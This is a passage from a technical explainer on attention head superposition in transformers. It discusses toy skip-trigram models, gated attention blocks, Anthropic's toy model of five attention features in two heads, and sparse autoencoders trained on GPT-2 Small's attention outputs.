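| Attended token | Completions raised by Head 0 | Completions raised by Head 1 |
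|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11, 12, 13, 14 |
| 2 | 12, 22, 23, 24 | 22 |
| 3 | 13, 33, 34 | 23, 33 |
| 4 | 14, 44 | 24, 34, 44 |

In a context with a 3 and a 4, Head 0 attends to the 3 and raises the logits of 13, 33 and 34. Head 1 attends to the 4 and raises the logits of 24, 34 and 44. Both heads raise the logit of 34, so it ends up highest. The same method works for all ten pairs.

Greenspan and Wynroe called this computation in superposition. Whatever it is called, the mechanism is interesting because a head that attends to a single token can still write something that depends on the rest of the context. They suggested looking for pairs of heads with reversed preferences in real language models. But they did not vary how often the signal tokens occurred, so they did not test the neuron theory's prediction that superposition increases with sparsity.

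### Chan's one-head solution

Lawrence Chan, whose distinction between superposition and polysemanticity came up earlier, objected in a comment on Greenspan and Wynroe's post that one head can solve the task. The head attends equally to every signal token. Its OV circuit raises each completion whose pair includes the attended token, using this 4-by-10 matrix:

| Attended token | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 33 | 34 | 44 |
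|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Average of 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

In a context with a 3 and a 4, each token gets half the attention, so the output is the average of their two rows. The right completion, 34, has a logit of 2, and the highest-scoring wrong ones, 33 and 44, have logits of 1.5. Multiplying the matrix by 20 widens the gap to 10, which gives the right completion a probability of about 99.99%.

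The matrix has entries of 3 to handle double tokens such as 33. If every nonzero entry were 2, two 3s in the context would give 13, 23, 33 and 34 the same logit. Raising the entry for 33 breaks the tie, but if the entry were 4 or more, the logit of 33 would equal or exceed that of 34 when the context has a 3 and a 4. Any value between 2 and 4 works.

The four rows are independent, so this matrix needs a d_head of at least 4. Greenspan and Wynroe had also reported that one head can solve the task if its d_head is at least 4. Their main model had two heads, each with a d_head of 5, which was more than enough. In Chan's view, each head represented half a feature, which is neither superposition nor even true polysemanticity.

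Chan suggested that the model split the work between two heads partly because each head has limited rank. This seems unlikely, since a matrix with four rows has a rank of at most 4, which a head with a d_head of 5 can represent. Training may arrive at the two-head solution because it is easier to find, or for some other reason unrelated to capacity.

He also criticised counting skip-trigrams. Written out naively, the task takes ten rules, one for each pair, and the model has only two heads. But Chan's solution replaces them with simpler rules that link each signal token to four completions, and one head can add these up. He called Anthropic's first example a cautionary tale. When a computation is spread over several heads in a confusing way, the model may be doing more than its heads have room for, or researchers may just not understand the algorithm.

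Wynroe conceded most of this. He wrote that the post had been sloppy about superposition, and that he now agreed that polysemanticity, distributed representations and interference are not sufficient for it. He had found the same one-head solution on paper before training anything. But he pointed out that two heads could also solve the task perfectly with a d_head of 1, which he considered less trivial. He regretted presenting the larger model, chosen because its plots were easier to read.

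The smaller model is a better candidate. A head with a d_head of 1 reads one number from the attended token and writes a multiple of one fixed vector. Two such heads can change the logits along only two dimensions, and the model has to distinguish ten completions within them. This is possible because only one completion is right at a time. For example, the model could represent the ten completions as vectors spaced around a circle, with the heads' output pointing towards the right one. Having more completions than dimensions, but needing only one at a time, is close to the situation in the 2022 toy model.

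It still would not show that there were too few heads, because each head with a d_head of 1 provides exactly one dimension, and an experiment with two such heads cannot distinguish too few heads from too few dimensions. Greenspan and Wynroe called overlap within a head's dimensions "bottleneck superposition" and thought it might occur together with the kind based on preferences.

The smaller models are also less well understood. In the reply, Wynroe attributes their success to the same system of preferences, but according to the post, models with a d_head below 3 sometimes learned a different scheme, in which both heads attended to the same tokens to varying degrees. Greenspan and Wynroe found this scheme much harder to understand and did not work out its algorithm.

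### Why a one-layer transformer is not a list of skip-trigrams

Both toy models relied on a 2021 paper by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, which described one-layer transformers without MLPs as ensembles of skip-trigrams and bigrams (rules that predict the next token from the current one alone) that one can read directly from the weights. A layer that followed a list of skip-trigrams would add a fixed amount to the logits for each rule that applied. In an attention layer, the amount depends on the other tokens in the context, because the softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one. The more a head attends to one token, the less it attends to all the others.

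A small example shows the difference. Suppose a text has three tokens: first A or B, then C or D, and then always Q. The next token is T after A and C or after B and D, and F after the other two combinations. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts by which A, B, C and D each favour T over F when the current token is Q. (Any bias from Q itself can be included in a and b.) A list of skip-trigrams would have to satisfy

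a + c > 0 and b + d > 0

a + d < 0 and b + c < 0

Adding up the first line gives a + b + c + d > 0, and adding up the second gives a + b + c + d < 0. No such list exists. Two attention heads can solve the problem, however:

- Head 0 attends to B if it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C and predicts T, or to D and predicts F.
- Head 1 attends to A if it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C and predicts F, or to D and predicts T.

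Attending to B turns off Head 0's other rules, just as attending to [0] turns off Head 1's cancellation in the July algorithm. Someone who read only the rule "C earlier, Q now, so T next" from Head 0's weights would miss that it applies only when B is absent. The head's behaviour depends on all the tokens in the context, and which rules matter in practice depends on which tokens tend to occur together.

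One can still use the 2021 vocabulary and describe this as skip-trigrams competing for attention, since the two attention tables contain all the information needed to work out the outcome. But this description does not support the count central to the May argument. A model that can make rules conditional on other tokens does not need a separate head, or a separate share of several heads, for each skip-trigram in its training data.

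*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) gives a trained example. In indirect object identification, a model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Adhikari reduced the sentence to two names, a repeat of one of them and a marker. The model then had to predict the name that had appeared only once. A one-layer model with one head gave each name a probability of about 50%, while a one-layer model with two heads was always right.

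The first head mostly output the sum of the correct and incorrect names, and the second mostly output the correct name minus the incorrect one. Adding the two outputs cancels the incorrect name and doubles the correct one. The separation was imperfect because the second head's output also pointed partly towards the sum and towards the correct name. The training data contained all 60 possible sequences, so the result shows what two heads can represent rather than how well they generalise.

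Adhikari links the result to the argument that one-layer transformers can do more than skip-trigrams. The task supports this argument only if skip-trigram rules ignore position. If the rules can use position, they could raise the logits of the first two names and lower that of the third, which would give the name that occurs once the highest logit. In either case, both heads are necessary for a single computation, and there are no extra tasks for them to share.

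### Gated attention blocks

Mathwin, Akar and Sharkey, in *Gated Attention Blocks*, tried to undo attention head superposition in the skip-trigram models. They replaced the attention layer with a larger one and trained it to produce the same outputs, with a penalty for using several heads at once. They cite the July correction but still describe the original models as being in superposition.

Each head in the new layer has an additional gate for every pair of positions. The head projects the residual stream at each position to a query gate and a key gate, takes their dot product and limits the result to between 0 and 1:

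G = clamp(Q_G K_Gᵀ, 0, 1)

Here Q_G and K_G contain the query gates and key gates, one row per position. The head multiplies its ordinary attention pattern A by G, entry by entry, so its output is (G ∘ A) X W_OV. In all the experiments, each gate was a single number, which was enough for rules that link one token to another. Unlike an ordinary head, a gated head can write nothing, because closing all its gates sets the row of the gated pattern to zero.

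The training loss is

L = L_reconstruction + α L_0.6

The first term is the squared difference between the outputs of the old and new layers. The second takes the gates of all heads for the same pair of positions and computes their L0.6 norm, (Σ_h g_h^0.6)^(1/0.6). One fully open gate and two half-open gates both sum to 1, but their norms are 1 and about 1.59, so the penalty favours using a single head. Mathwin and colleagues normalised the value and output weights to prevent the model from making the gates tiny and the output weights huge.

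In the main experiment, the original model had four heads and five rules: [0]…[1]→[6], [0]…[2]→[7], [0]…[3]→[8], [0]…[4]→[9] and [0]…[5]→[10]. Mathwin and colleagues counted a head as encoding a rule if the model still gave the right completion the highest logit after they removed any combination of the other heads. By this test, four rules were each encoded by a single head, but [0]…[4]→[9] depended on all four heads.

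The new layer had twice as many heads as the original. After training on 100,000 sequences of 11 tokens, it encoded each of the five rules in a single head. The method also worked for a model with two heads and three rules, one with three heads and four rules, and models with hand-set weights. Several heads in the new layer seemed to do nothing, though Mathwin and colleagues did not check whether these heads helped reduce the reconstruction error in other ways.

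If the original model was not in superposition, the method instead removed the dependence of one rule on several heads. That can be useful, because a rule is easier to understand when one head implements it, whatever the reason for the original arrangement. But the result does not show that the original model had five separate features packed into four heads, since two heads would have been enough for all five rules.

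The penalty also discourages the July algorithm because, when [0] is absent, that algorithm needs two heads to attend from the current token to itself so that their outputs cancel. Assigning one head to each rule avoids this. The head for [0]…[1]→[4] opens its gate only from [1] to [0], so it never writes anything that another head has to cancel. The new layer may therefore have replaced one algorithm with another. Mathwin and colleagues did not study in detail whether the two layers work the same way internally. They did notice that heads in the original trained layers often did not give full attention to [0], although their account of superposition would require it.

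It is also unclear which part of the method matters. Eight heads are enough to give each of five rules its own head, and a gate can switch a head off. Mathwin and colleagues did not extensively compare their method with an ordinary layer of eight heads, or with gates but no penalty. They reported informally that too strong a penalty prevented the model from learning any rules and that too weak a penalty left the rules spread across heads.

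One of the models with hand-set weights, which had three rules and two heads with a d_head of 1, comes closer to superposition in the neuron sense. Each head encoded one rule alone, and the third rule relied on the two heads' outputs reinforcing each other for the right completion and cancelling for the wrong ones. The three completions had to share two dimensions, much like the three tasks in two heads that Chughtai and colleagues described. The gated layer separated these rules too, which shows that the method can handle such an arrangement, but not that training produces one.

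A commenter on the post listed three situations that the method cannot handle. The simplest is several heads attending to different tokens, as in Greenspan and Wynroe's model. The penalty compares the gates of different heads only for the same pair of positions, so it has no effect on heads that attend to different positions. Mathwin and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation and suggested that a penalty along another dimension of the gates might help.

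A model could also spread rules over heads in different layers. The commenter imagined two layers with n heads each. If every rule uses either one head or a pair of heads in the same layer, there are 2n single heads and n(n − 1) pairs, which makes room for n² + n rules. A model with more rules would have to use pairs that span both layers. This calculation assumes each head or pair can hold only one rule, but the July algorithm shows a single pair can hold many. So the model would not have to spread rules across layers, but if it did, a penalty within each layer would not detect it.

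The remaining case is tasks too big for one head. Suppose tasks A, B and C each copy twice as much information as a head can carry. With three heads, Heads 1 and 2 could do A, Heads 2 and 3 could do B, and Heads 3 and 1 could do C. With six heads, each task could have its own pair. The penalty doesn't favour the separate pairs, because two heads attend to the same token for each task in both arrangements.

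This is the commenter's most convincing example of superposition. The three tasks need as many dimensions as six heads provide, but they share three heads, which can work only if the tasks rarely apply to the same token. Mathwin and colleagues' method would not change these heads. In reply, they agreed with the list and thought variants of the method might resolve other forms of superposition within one layer, but not across layers.

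## A toy model with five attention features in two heads

The number of attention features in the skip-trigram models' task was unclear. Anthropic's toy model of January 2024 avoids this problem because the researchers chose the features themselves. There are five, each a complete attention head with its own attention pattern and OV weights, and the model has to imitate all five with only two heads.

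Anthropic built the model in these steps:

1. The researchers generated random OV weights W_1 to W_5 for the five true heads and kept them fixed. The weights were highly sparse, meaning that most entries were zero.
2. For each sample, they filled the residual stream X at several positions with random numbers, and drew a random, equally sparse attention pattern A_i for each true head.
3. The target output was ReLU(Σ_i A_i X W_i).
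4. The model received the five patterns and learned a mixing matrix M with two rows and five columns. It used M to combine the patterns into two, Â_h = Σ_i M_hi A_i, and used the same M to combine the OV weights into two, Ŵ_h = Σ_j M_hj W_j.
5. The model's output was ReLU(Σ_h Â_h X Ŵ_h), and training minimised its squared difference from the target.

Training therefore adjusts only the ten numbers in M. Column i of M, written m_i, records how much feature i uses each of the two heads, so it is a point in a plane. Anthropic plotted the five points and described their geometry as striking and strongly reminiscent of the 2022 model of neurons, but did not name the shape in the text. Since the 2022 model arranged five sparse features as a pentagon, the numerical examples below assume a regular pentagon, but the derivation holds for any M. Anthropic asked readers to treat the result like preliminary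 work that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

### Where the interference comes from

Substituting the mixed patterns and weights into the model's output, before the ReLU, gives

Σ_h Â_h X Ŵ_h = Σ_h (Σ_i M_hi A_i) X (Σ_j M_hj W_j)

= Σ_i Σ_j (Σ_h M_hi M_hj) A_i X W_j

= Σ_i Σ_j (m_i · m_j) A_i X W_j

The numbers m_i · m_j are the entries of MᵀM, which is the Gram matrix from the neuron model with M in place of the matrix that compressed the features into fewer dimensions. Each term with i = j is the intended effect of feature i, scaled by the squared length of m_i. In every other term, the model attends where feature i attends but moves the information feature j would move.

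For example, let feature 1 copy surnames and feature 2 report whether a noun is plural, and suppose only feature 1 applies at some position. It attends to a single token, whose residual stream vector is x. With a regular pentagon, the output at that position before the ReLU is

xW_1 + 0.31 xW_2 − 0.81 xW_3 − 0.81 xW_4 + 0.31 xW_5

The model copies the surname correctly, but it also adds 31% of what features 2 and 5 would each have moved from it. It subtracts 81% of what features 3 and 4 would each have moved.

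The correspondence with neurons is exact for a single pair of positions, where attention weights have the role that feature activations had in the 2022 model. The five attention weights between the two positions are mostly zero because the patterns are sparse. M compresses the list of weights into two numbers, one per head, and multiplying the list by MᵀM gives the strength with which the model applies each W_j to the attended token.

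Collisions are different, because attention features can read from different tokens. Suppose features 1 and 3 apply at the same position, with feature 1 attending to token x and feature 3 to token z. Feature 1's part of the output is then xW_1 − 0.81 zW_1. The second term subtracts information read from the wrong token, so the error depends on what z contains. Features that apply at different positions don't collide, because each row of an attention pattern affects only its own position. Attention features can therefore be fairly common in a text and still rarely interfere in this way.

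### Why the OV weights had to be sparse

Anthropic usually saw no signs of superposition when the OV weights were dense. The researchers did not explain this, but the formula suggests a reason. Each feature's readout passes through its own ReLU in the neuron model, whereas the attention model applies the ReLU to each output coordinate after all the terms are summed. In the attention model, the ReLU can therefore remove an error only if the error isn't mixed with something else.

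Suppose each feature moves a value of 1 to its own coordinate when it applies, and only feature 1 applies. Before the ReLU, the five coordinates contain 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. As in the neuron model, the ReLU removes the two negative errors but leaves the two errors of 0.31. A bias could reduce these, but Anthropic's description doesn't include one.

Now suppose all five features write to the same coordinate. It receives 1 + 0.31 − 0.81 − 0.81 + 0.31, which is zero, while the target is 1. The interference cancels the signal, so no function applied afterwards can recover it from that coordinate. If the five values are instead independent and have mean zero and equal variance, the interference has 1.5 times the variance of the signal. Sparse OV weights make such overlaps between outputs less common.

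The values that the features move also have to be mostly positive. Negative overlaps are harmless in the 2022 model because its features are never negative, so a negative overlap always produces a negative error, which the ReLU removes. In the attention model, the sign of an error also depends on xW_j. If xW_j is negative as often as positive, the ReLU removes half of the errors whatever the sign of the overlap, so negative overlaps have no advantage. Anthropic did not say whether the random numbers were positive.

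### Features chosen in advance

The objection that undermined the skip-trigram models doesn't apply to this model, because its features are fixed. Two heads could implement many skip-trigrams because the rules shared a simpler structure. Five independent random patterns share no such structure, and the model can't learn another algorithm because it can only change M.

For the same reason, the toy model cannot show that a transformer would learn features like these. It demonstrates that five given features can share two heads, but because it receives its features as input, it cannot be used to determine whether the heads of a language model contain more features than heads. He et al. say that Anthropic's model directly demonstrates attention superposition, and they include it in a list of evidence from transformer language models. Anthropic's list of open problems in the same notes includes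 a more demanding experiment, which is to build a toy model without superposition, compress it into a smaller one, and study how the two models' weights are related and what errors result.

Filling the residual stream with random numbers also makes interference hard to avoid, because every token then contains something for every feature to read. In a language model, the tokens that one feature attends to may contain nothing that another feature's OV weights can read. The term A_i X W_j is then zero, however large m_i · m_j is. A feature that copies surnames and one that measures the indentation of code could even have identical columns in M without causing errors, because surname tokens contain no information about indentation.

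The model also has no equivalent of d_head. Each of the two mixed OV matrices is a weighted sum of five matrices, so its rank can be as high as the sum of their ranks. This helps separate the effects of having too few heads from those of having too few dimensions in each head. Real heads have both limits, and features whose combined rank exceeds d_head would interfere in ways the formula leaves out.

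### Patterns that a real head can produce

A pentagon centred on the origin always has some corners with negative coordinates, so the mixed patterns Â_h contain negative attention weights, which real heads cannot have. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of a vision model, proves that the possible outputs of one head are exactly the weighted averages of its value vectors. A head can have negative OV weights, but they reverse the sign of everything it attends to, so the head cannot use the same OV weights to add what one feature fetches and subtract what another fetches.

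The interference formula still holds under this restriction, in a slightly different form. Let p_i be the list of attention weights that feature i receives from the heads, and let r_j be the list of amounts of W_j in the heads' OV weights. The entries of p_i must now be positive or zero, while those of r_j can have any sign. The coefficient of A_i X W_j is then p_i · r_j. The 2022 model and Anthropic's attention model are the special case in which each feature's two lists are the same.

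Five attention features in two heads can't be arranged as a pentagon. The vectors p_i all lie in the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive, so among any three of them, one lies between the other two and is a positive combination of them. If r_j gives a positive readout for this middle feature, it must also give one for at least one of the other two. The ReLU can't remove that error, though very unequal attention weights can make it small.

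A third head solves the problem. Give feature i the angle θ_i = 72° × i, give the three heads the angles φ_h = 0°, 120° and 240°, and set

attention weight of feature i in head h = (1 + cos(θ_i − φ_h)) / 3

amount of W_j in head h = −0.447 + 2.894 cos(θ_j − φ_h)

Every attention weight is between 0 and 2/3, and the rest of each head's attention can go to an attention sink that writes nothing. Multiplying the lists gives a coefficient of 1 for the right feature, 0 for its two neighbours on the pentagon and −1.62 for the other two. After the ReLU, the model makes no error when only one feature applies, provided that each feature writes positive values to its own coordinates. Five features can therefore share heads with ordinary, positive attention, but they need three heads rather than two.

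This still leaves out the softmax. Linear mixing assumes that the weights for two features add up, but in a real head the weights over all tokens must sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Suppose a head gives 30% of its attention to the relevant token when one feature applies, and the rest to the sink. If a second feature applies at the same position and gives another token an equally high score, each of the two tokens receives 23%, because the softmax divides by a larger total. A head would also have to produce the intermediate weights reliably, using scores whose rank is at most d_head.

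It is unclear whether trained heads use intermediate weights in this way. In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, Greenspan and Wynroe suggested that heads in real models, like those in their toy model, often attend to one important token at a time. The heads in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* gave the correct token about 80% of their attention on average. In that model, eight heads with eight dimensions each had to handle 12,800 classes, and heads with the same average pattern often attended differently on individual sequences. That average could come from partial attention on every sequence or from nearly full attention on four sequences out of five.

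The multitoken transcoders that Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Progress on Attention* mix the patterns of real heads linearly, as the toy model does, and allow negative weights. Like the toy model, they take the patterns as given, and Jermyn and colleagues consider their biggest remaining question to be why models attend where they do.

### Removing the ReLU

An attention layer adds its output directly to the residual stream, without a ReLU. The derivation of the interference matrix still holds because it concerns the sum before the ReLU, but the reason for sharing heads no longer applies. The table compares three ways of fitting five equally important features into two heads, with positive and negative mixing weights allowed. It gives the average squared error when one feature applies alone, each feature writes to its own coordinate, and the value to be moved is 1. The vectors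 in each arrangement have the length that minimizes this error.

| Arrangement | Error with the ReLU | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Two features have a head each, three are left out | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two antipodal pairs, one feature is left out | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Regular pentagon | 0.16 | 0.60 |

With the ReLU, the pentagon is slightly better than two antipodal pairs, and both are far better than giving two features a head each and leaving out the other three. Without the ReLU, all three arrangements are equally good. If the features differ in importance, leaving out three becomes the best choice, as in the linear neuron model.

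*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition partly by how features are decoded. Feature directions must overlap, and a single decoder from a specified class must recover each feature to a specified accuracy. In the paper's example of two sparse features in one dimension, the share of variance that a ReLU decoder leaves unexplained approaches zero as the features become rarer. A linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. Whether an attention output holds features in usable superposition can therefore depend on the decoder.

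In a transformer, the MLP layer after the attention layer could act as the nonlinear reader. Its neurons would have to separate the heads' interference from everything else in the residual stream, whereas the ReLU in the toy model receives only the attention output. Sparsity in the OV weights would also have to be defined differently, because rotating the residual stream's coordinates, together with the weights that read and write them, could make sparse weights dense without changing the computation. It would instead mean that each attention feature affects only a few MLP neurons.

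The softmax that turns logits into predictions is another possible reader. Anthropic's notes of January 2024 describe how a single neuron can represent three mutually exclusive features by taking the values 1, 2 and 3. If the neuron's value is x, logits of x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8 make the first answer most likely at 1, the second at 2 and the third at 3. The researchers found a neuron roughly like this in a one-layer model trained to have sparse activations. It was weakly active on personal pronouns and strongly active on the "m" of "diplomacy", and the model made sensible predictions in both cases. A head could in principle use different amounts of attention in the same way. This would fit several features into one head without negative weights, but their arrangement would not resemble a pentagon.

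*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* describes trained softmax heads that share tasks without a later ReLU. Each of the two tasks depends on four of six input numbers, two of which matter for both tasks. The model sees 40 examples with their answers and must predict both answers for a new input. Its heads attend almost equally to all the examples, but a positive head attends slightly more to those similar to the new input, and a negative head to dissimilar ones. Subtracting one head's output from the other's gives each example a positive or negative weight, while a single softmax head can only give positive weights. Because the differences in attention are small, linear mixing is also a good approximation.

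The formula closely resembles the one for five features in two heads. For each head, a task has an output weight and a group of input numbers has an attention weight. The dot product of these two lists of weights determines how much the group affects the task's prediction. In the trained three-head model, the products were close to 1 for the groups that each task needs and 0 for the group that only the other task needs. The unwanted effects cancelled across the heads, so the model did not need a ReLU to remove them.

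The cancellation can be exact because three heads provide one independent dimension for each of the two tasks. The output weights for each task sum to zero, so there is one fewer dimension than there are heads. Two heads provide only one dimension, and the trained two-head model used the same weighting of the input numbers for both tasks. Four tasks in four heads would test superposition better if each task had its own input numbers, because the four tasks would then have only three dimensions. According to the study, more tasks should produce more complex sharing, but its models were trained on only two.

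## Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

Researchers chose the toy models' features or rules in advance, but they have to find those of a language model. One way is to train a sparse autoencoder on the attention heads' outputs, as Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did for three language models in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*.

At position t, each head h first takes a weighted average of value vectors:

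z_h = Σ_s A_h(t, s) v_h(s)

Here s runs over the current and earlier positions, and v_h(s) is the list of d_head numbers that the head's value weights extract from token s. The layer joins the z_h of all heads end to end into one vector, z_cat, and multiplies it by an output matrix. Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on z_cat because each of its coordinates belongs to a known head. They expected to find the same features after the output matrix, since the matrix is linear. They trained one SAE per layer rather than one per head, so that a feature could draw on several heads.

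### Dividing a feature among heads and tokens

The decoder direction d_i of feature i is as long as z_cat, so it can be cut into one slice d_i,h for each head. The length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature, and the share of head h is

‖d_i,h‖ / Σ_k ‖d_i,k‖

These shares are fixed once the SAE is trained. A second measure, direct feature attribution, divides up a single activation. Before the ReLU, and leaving out biases, the activation is the dot product of z_cat with the feature's encoder weights w_i. Cutting w_i into slices as well gives

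w_i · z_cat = Σ_h w_i,h · z_h = Σ_h Σ_s A_h(t, s) (w_i,h · v_h(s))

Each term in the last sum belongs to one head and one source token. Adding up the terms for one head or one source token gives that head's or token's contribution to the activation.

Suppose a layer has two heads with two dimensions each, and a feature has the direction (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8). Its slices for the two heads have lengths 0.6 and 0.8, so Head 1's share by weights is 43% and Head 2's is 57%. Suppose also that the product w_i,h · v_h(s) is 4 for "Which" and 0 for "book" in Head 1, and 5 and 1 in Head 2. The table shows two texts in which the heads divide their attention differently.

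| Text and head | Attention to "Which" | Attention to "book" | From "Which" | From "book" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1, Head 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Text 1, Head 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Text 2, Head 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Text 2, Head 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.25 | 4 |

The feature's activation is 5 in both texts, but Head 1 supplies 60% of it in the first and 20% in the second. The feature still adds the same vector, 5d_i, to the reconstruction both times.

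The same division can continue into earlier layers. If the attention patterns and layer normalisation (a rescaling step) are held at their recorded values, each value vector is a linear function of the outputs of earlier layers. Kissane and colleagues used this to build a tool that traces features of GPT-2 Small from one attention layer back to earlier ones. The tool cannot trace features through MLP layers because their neurons are nonlinear.

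### How good the dictionaries were

The three models were GELU-2L, a two-layer model designed for interpretability research, GPT-2 Small, and Google's Gemma-2B.

| Model | Layers studied | Features per dictionary | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-2L | 1 | 16,384 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-2 Small | all 12 | 24,576 or 49,152 | 3 to 21 | 76% to 99% | 60% to 97%, average 80% |
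| Gemma-2B | 1 | 16,384 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

Loss recovered compares the model's prediction loss with the original attention output, with the SAE's copy of it, and with zeros in its place. If the losses are 3.0, 3.1 and 3.5, the score is 80%, because the copy avoids 80% of the increase in loss that zeros cause. Kissane and colleagues warn that zeros may be too harsh a baseline, which would inflate the score. The score is also a poor way to compare these SAEs with SAEs on the residual stream, since deleting the whole stream raises the loss far more than deleting the output of one layer.

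For the last column, two of the researchers inspected 30 random features from each SAE, excluding any that were almost never active. They counted a feature as interpretable if they could see a clear pattern in its 20 strongest examples and in a sample of weaker ones. This is a matter of judgement. The sample is also small, so the lowest rate in GPT-2 Small, 60%, has a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 77%.

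### Families of features

Three families of features appeared in all the models. Induction features predict that a certain token will come next because it followed the same token earlier in the text. Local context features are active for a short stretch with a clear end, such as a question, while high-level context features are active for most of a text on some subject, such as pets. GPT-2 Small also had features for repeated tokens, for the next item in a sequence, for names about to recur, and for suppressing a word that had already appeared. Another feature predicted "half" after phrases like "two and a". This surprised the researchers because checking that two conditions hold at once seemed more like something an MLP layer would do.

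One induction feature of GELU-2L predicts "board" and is active on the second "black" in a text that contains "blackboard" earlier. It is inactive when "board" is likely for another reason, as after "ran her fingernails on a chalk", but becomes active if "chalkboard" appeared earlier. Deleting the feature increased the model's loss, and 82% of the increase came from places where "board" was the correct next token. A single induction head, 1.6 (head 6 in layer 1, both counted from zero), accounted for 94% of the variance in the feature's direct attribution.

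Many other features depended on the same head. Kissane and colleagues selected the 586 features for which head 1.6 had a share of at least 60%, and tested whether each was active before repeats of the token it predicted but not before its first occurrence. Of these, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 features in which the head had a share below 10%. A complete dictionary might need an induction feature for each of the about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

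A head that copies whatever followed the last occurrence of the current token performs one interpretable operation, so it implements one attention feature. An SAE represents the results of that operation as hundreds of separate directions. A layer can therefore have far more SAE features than heads, even if each head performs only one operation.

### A survey of 144 heads

Kissane and colleagues used the weight-based shares to examine every head in GPT-2 Small, looking at the ten features in which each head had the largest share. In the first four layers, these features were mostly about single words and short phrases. In the middle layers, they were about more complex grammar and concepts, such as giving reasons or comparing quantities, and in the last layer they were mostly about grammar again. The researchers found heads already known from earlier work, including induction heads and successor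 heads, as well as some new ones. All ten features of head 8.1, for example, copied a preposition from earlier in the text.

In 14 of the 144 heads, all ten features were closely related. Another eight heads had only one or two exceptions, and four had features in exactly two groups. The features of the other 118 heads (82%) were more varied. The estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles includes every head except the first 14, even the eight with only one or two exceptions.

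The researchers consider the 90% share a lower bound, because one unrelated feature rules out a single role, while a head whose ten features are all related could still have other roles. However, the count depends on which features the annotator considers related. All ten features of head 5.10 tracked the topic of the text, but the annotator classed the head as having several roles because the topics differed. An SAE may also learn a misleading feature, so the true share could be below 90%.

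The SAE features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, such as the 8 from "Image 2/8" to "Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. An experiment without SAEs confirmed this by deleting each head in layer 10 in turn. Deleting head 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks.

The survey cannot measure how often heads work together, because it ranks features by one head's share, which favours features that depend mainly on that head. Kissane and colleagues note that this ranking does not detect a head's part in attention head superposition.

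### Two kinds of induction head

Layer 5 of GPT-2 Small has two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5, and it was unclear why the model had both. The top features of head 5.1 were mostly active when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage, such as when "A B" appears again after an earlier "A B C". The top features of head 5.5 often required only one matching token. Kissane and colleagues called these behaviors long-prefix and short-prefix induction.

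They then tested the idea without the SAEs. On random tokens with repeated passages, they measured how much attention each head gave to the token that induction would predict. For head 5.1, this rose from less than 0.3 with one matching token to more than 0.7 with longer matches. For head 5.5, it was already about 0.7 with one matching token. In ordinary text, they took cases of long-prefix induction and replaced a token so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

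Researchers had considered groups of induction heads a possible sign of superposition. In this layer, at least part of the apparent redundancy is explained by the two heads having different functions. These functions still overlap, because both heads attend to the same token when the match is long. Both can then contribute to the same prediction, even if neither lacks capacity.

### The indirect-object circuit

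The SAEs also helped with a question about indirect object identification, where a model has to predict "Mary" after "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the last group of heads attend less to "John" and copy "Mary". Part of the information concerns the position of the first "John", but Wang and colleagues did not work out how the model represents it.

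Kissane and colleagues wrote the attention output of layer 5 at the second "John" as a sum of SAE features plus an error term, then deleted the features one at a time. Hundreds of features were active there in at least one sentence, but only three had a large effect on the model's preference for the right name. All three were active on repeated tokens and depended on whether the earlier copy came before or after "and". This suggested that the model records which side of "and" the earlier copy was on, rather than its absolute position or its distance from the second.

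To test this, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from a different sentence. That sentence had new names and extra text before them and between the two mentions of the repeated name, but the repeated name was still on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, measured against deleting the outputs. When the other sentence differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", the model kept 43%. With five other substitutes for "and", it kept between 29% and 68%.

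This is the best evidence in the paper that the features matter to the model's computation, because the experiment could have contradicted a hypothesis that came from the SAEs. The evidence covers only part of the circuit, since on this task the SAEs for layer 0 and layers 7 to 11 had too much reconstruction error for the researchers to trace the whole computation. They suspect that the later layers use many features for particular names, which are too rare for an SAE to have much chance of learning them.

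### A feature built by three heads

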